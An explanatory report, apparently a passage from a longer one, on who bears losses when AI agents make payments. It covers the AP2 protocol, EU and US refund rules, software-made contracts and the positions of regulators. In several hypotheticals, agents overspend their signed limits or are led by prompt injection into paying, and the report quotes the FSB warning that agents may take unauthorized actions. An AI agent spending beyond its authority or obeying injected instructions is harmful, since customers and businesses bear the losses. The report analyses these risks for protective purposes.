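AP2's published specification does not show that anyone uses the protocol. Its sample programs simulate the payment providers, and its documentation says fully delegated purchases will come "in the near future". Google already has a separate feature that buys from shops' websites at a user's direction. Lumar (2026), a software vendor that tracks such protocols, listed no verified production use of AP2 by third parties in July 2026. This is weak evidence that AP2 is unused, because shops that use it publish nothing that Lumar's software could detect.

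AP2 and Verifiable Intent are also not yet FIDO standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) accepted them in April and said that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would review and develop them. Having both networks involved makes a common standard more likely, but each also has its own scheme to promote.

OpenAI's checkout went live in September 2025, starting with purchases from US sellers on Etsy. The user confirmed every order. In March 2026 OpenAI shifted its focus to product search and let merchants use their own checkouts.

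GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) reports a live payment in September 2026 to Trussell, a British charity that supports food banks. An agent discussed the donation with the donor and set up a direct debit inside the chat. GoCardless calls this the UK's first live agentic payment from one bank account to another. But the donor confirmed the payment in a GoCardless checkout, so the test provides little evidence about agents that spend money while the customer is absent.

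### Unauthorized payments in the EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank or other payment provider. A mandate therefore might not count as consent if the provider never agreed to accept one. If a customer denies authorizing a payment, the provider has to prove that it authenticated the payment correctly. A record that someone used the customer's card or credential does not necessarily prove consent.

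The provider must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer can lose up to €50 if someone misused a lost or stolen card, and the whole amount if the customer committed fraud or was grossly negligent.

If an agent with a signed limit of €200 pays €250, the customer has a strong argument that the payment was unauthorized. If it pays €199 for poor shoes, the customer probably consented to the payment and has to rely on other rights. EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, and many shops accept returns. The hardest case is a vague instruction, such as when an agent told to "buy what the office needs" buys a €900 coffee machine. The directive has no rule for deciding how far consent given to an AI agent extends.

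Another refund right covers authorized payments that the payee collects, including many card payments and direct debits. The payer has eight weeks to claim a refund if the authorization did not state the exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. This right might apply to an open mandate, which states only a maximum. But a bank could argue that the agent later signed the exact amount on the payer's behalf, and which signature counts is untested.

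These rules help consumers more than they help the company with the accounts-payable agent, because a business and its bank can agree to exclude several of them, including the rules on proof and the €50 cap. The company should therefore check its contract before it gives an agent access to the account.

EU negotiators reached a deal on replacement rules in November 2025. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *UK Payment Services Regulation* (2026), the rules on how providers treat customers will move into a new Payment Services Regulation, alongside a third directive. The current rules apply until the new ones take effect. The deal extends refunds to some victims of criminals who impersonate their bank, but it does not clearly cover losses when a web page deceives a customer's agent.

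### A customer who hands over access in the US

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, is less favourable to customers who hand over access. It defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer makes without actual authority and that gives the consumer no benefit. If the consumer gave someone a card, code or other access device, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

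Under the official commentary, if a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority a consumer gave them, the consumer is fully liable until the bank has been notified. Suppose a customer gives an agent her debit card details and tells it to spend no more than $100, but it spends $900. If the company that runs the agent counts as the person she gave the card to, she bears the whole $900. If the agent is only her tool, the bank can argue that she made the payment herself. Either way, she may have no claim against the bank.

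A narrow token could strengthen her legal position. The regulation defines an access device as something the consumer can use to make transfers, so a token that only the agent can use may not qualify. The bank would also find it harder to argue that she gave the agent access to $900 if the token was limited to $100. These arguments appear to be untested.

The rules differ if a criminal steals the card details from the agent, because the customer did not give them to the criminal. Her loss is generally limited to $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it. Reporting later can raise this to $500, or more if she does not report transfers shown on a statement within 60 days. Prompt injection falls between these cases, because the attacker never holds the card but causes an agent with legitimate access to spend the money. A customer who stops trusting an agent should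 therefore notify the bank as well as the agent's provider.

A different rule covers credit cards and generally limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50. But use counts as authorized if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, and a card issuer could argue that an agent with the customer's card details had at least apparent authority.

Neither consumer rule protects the company's bank transfer to Alder Supplies. In the US, state law on commercial transfers can make a business bear the loss from an unauthorized payment if its bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on.

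### Contracts made by software

Payment law determines whether the customer's bank owes a refund, but the customer may still owe the merchant the price. US law has recognised contracts made by software for over 25 years. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person it binds. A signed mandate helps the merchant show this for a purchase within the mandate's limits.

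The uniform act also lets people avoid the effects of some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, if it gave them no chance to correct the error. This would help someone who mistyped an order to a shop's bot, but it does not obviously help someone whose own agent ordered the wrong thing.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The programs did exactly what their code specified, so the court judged the claim of mistake by what the programmer knew. This approach may not work for AI agents, because a language model's choices are much less predictable.

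To shop on a website, an agent may need the site's permission as well as the user's. In March 2026, a US federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Comet, a browser with a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. The case concerns access to computers, not who pays for an agent's mistaken purchase.

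### What regulators have said

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent, and what liabilities this could create. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms that deal with customers' agents should work out how to recognise an agent, what it may do and what the customer has consented to. Regulated firms remain responsible for complying with the rules even when another company supplies the AI. An agent's developer may also need authorization if its product provides payment services, whatever the developer calls itself.

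The FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, found that the payment rules assume a person approves each transaction and do not yet fit agents acting on standing instructions, according to GoCardless. The Treasury then opened a consultation on payment law, which closed on 6 October. A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026) says the consultation asked how the rules on authentication, consent and liability should change for agents. The government has already decided to remove the detailed requirements for strong customer authentication from legislation so that the FCA can write more flexible ones. It has also promised a "trust framework" covering liability and the identification of agents, but has not yet decided who will bear which losses.

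The Financial Stability Board's guidance covers financial institutions' own use of AI. In a June 2026 draft, the Board recommended human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above a set amount, according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. It also suggested treating agents as "synthetic employees". In its final report, published on 15 October, the Board dropped that comparison and warned that agents do not reason like humans, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). It also warned that agents may act outside their intended boundaries and take unauthorized actions. The Board's recommendations are not binding and do not give customers a right to a refund.

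AP2 also leaves liability to others. Its records are meant to help card networks decide disputes, but the protocol has no rules for who should win. A bank that refunds a customer may try to recover the money from the merchant through the card network, and the merchant may blame the agent's provider. Whether the provider pays will depend largely on its contracts, which often limit its liability. Until legislators or courts settle who is liable, a company that lets an agent spend money should get written answers from its bank and the agent's provider on who pays if the agent exceeds its limits or if an attacker tricks it into a payment within them.
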